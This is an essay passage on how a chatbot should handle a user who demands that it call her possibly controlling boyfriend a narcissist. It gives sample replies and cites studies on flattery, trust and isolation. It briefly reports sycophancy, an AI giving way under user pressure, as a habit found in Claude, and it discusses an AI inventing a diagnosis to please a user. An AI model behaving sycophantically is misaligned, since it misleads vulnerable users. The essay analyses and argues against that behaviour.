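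Suppose it isn't, and she writes, "Yes, and you're still defending him. He told my sister I'm unstable, and now she won't listen to me. Just say it." This time she has given the assistant new information, and its answer should change:

"I didn't know about your sister. If he's telling your family you're unstable, that makes it harder for you to get help, and together with the phone and the silence, it looks much more like a pattern of control. I take that seriously. I can't tell from this whether he has a disorder, and if I said yes, I'd be making it up. Is there anyone who has seen how he treats you?"

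The chatbot judges his conduct more firmly now because the evidence is stronger, but its answer about the disorder is the same because nothing she added bears on it much. Updating on evidence like this differs from giving way under pressure, a habit Anthropic found in Claude. If she had only repeated "just say it", neither judgment should have changed. The new question also matters for what she does next, since a friend who has seen the mocking might help in a way her sister currently won't.

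An experiment with 224 people gives some idea of how users react when a chatbot changes its position. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) compared complimentary and neutral chatbots that either adapted their stance to the user's or kept their own. Adapting made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and trustworthy, but made the neutral one seem more authentic and trustworthy. This supports leaving out praise when a chatbot concedes a point. Sun also warns that a neutral chatbot could win more trust than it deserves by drifting toward whatever the user thinks. If the assistant calmly came around to "narcissist", the woman might mistakenly trust it more.

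If she asks a third time, the assistant shouldn't repeat its reason. It can just say "My answer on that hasn't changed" and then offer something useful about her sister or the phone.

### When no wording will satisfy the user

Some users will dislike any wording that declines the label. A user who wants a screenshot for a custody dispute has no use for "I can't tell". Someone whose family has called her a liar for years may feel that anything short of full agreement is yet another response that sides with the person she is accusing. Others have already decided that the label fits and want the chatbot to agree.

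Adding warmth won't win over every user. Yu and Rau found that people generally rated moderately supportive replies as the warmest and flattering ones as less warm. But when the conflict was in a personal relationship, warmth ratings rose again for the most extreme flattery. The participants Hobbs and colleagues surveyed were also divided, so a reply that satisfies one user may seem like pandering to another.

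The assistant can decline to endorse "narcissist" without correcting the user every time she says it. She can keep saying "my narcissist boyfriend" while the assistant talks about "the way he treats you", and they can still make a plan. The assistant can also tell her who might answer the question better. A clinician would have to assess her boyfriend to diagnose him, and he may refuse, but a therapist of her own could discuss his behavior with her over months.

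If that isn't enough, the assistant should let her be dissatisfied. Her trust matters because it makes her more likely to use sound advice. If the assistant invents a diagnosis to keep it, she will be relying on something false, perhaps when she decides whether to leave or what to tell a judge.

A serious objection is that a woman who closes the app in anger may go to a chatbot that tells her what she wants to hear and never mentions a helpline. So if her messages suggest that she is both frightened and losing patience, the assistant should give her the helpline and the warning about her phone before saying what it can't diagnose. It still shouldn't confirm the label, because it would be making the answer up.

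Getting her to return to the chatbot is a poor goal in any case. In another of their experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with either an agreeable or a neutral AI, then imagine discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the agreeable AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand them, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough. The effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations), but they could further isolate a woman whose partner may be cutting her off from her family. More encouragingly, Wan and Hwang noticed that participants who thought AI had helped their relationships tended to use it less over time, some of them because they had learned to handle such conversations on their own.
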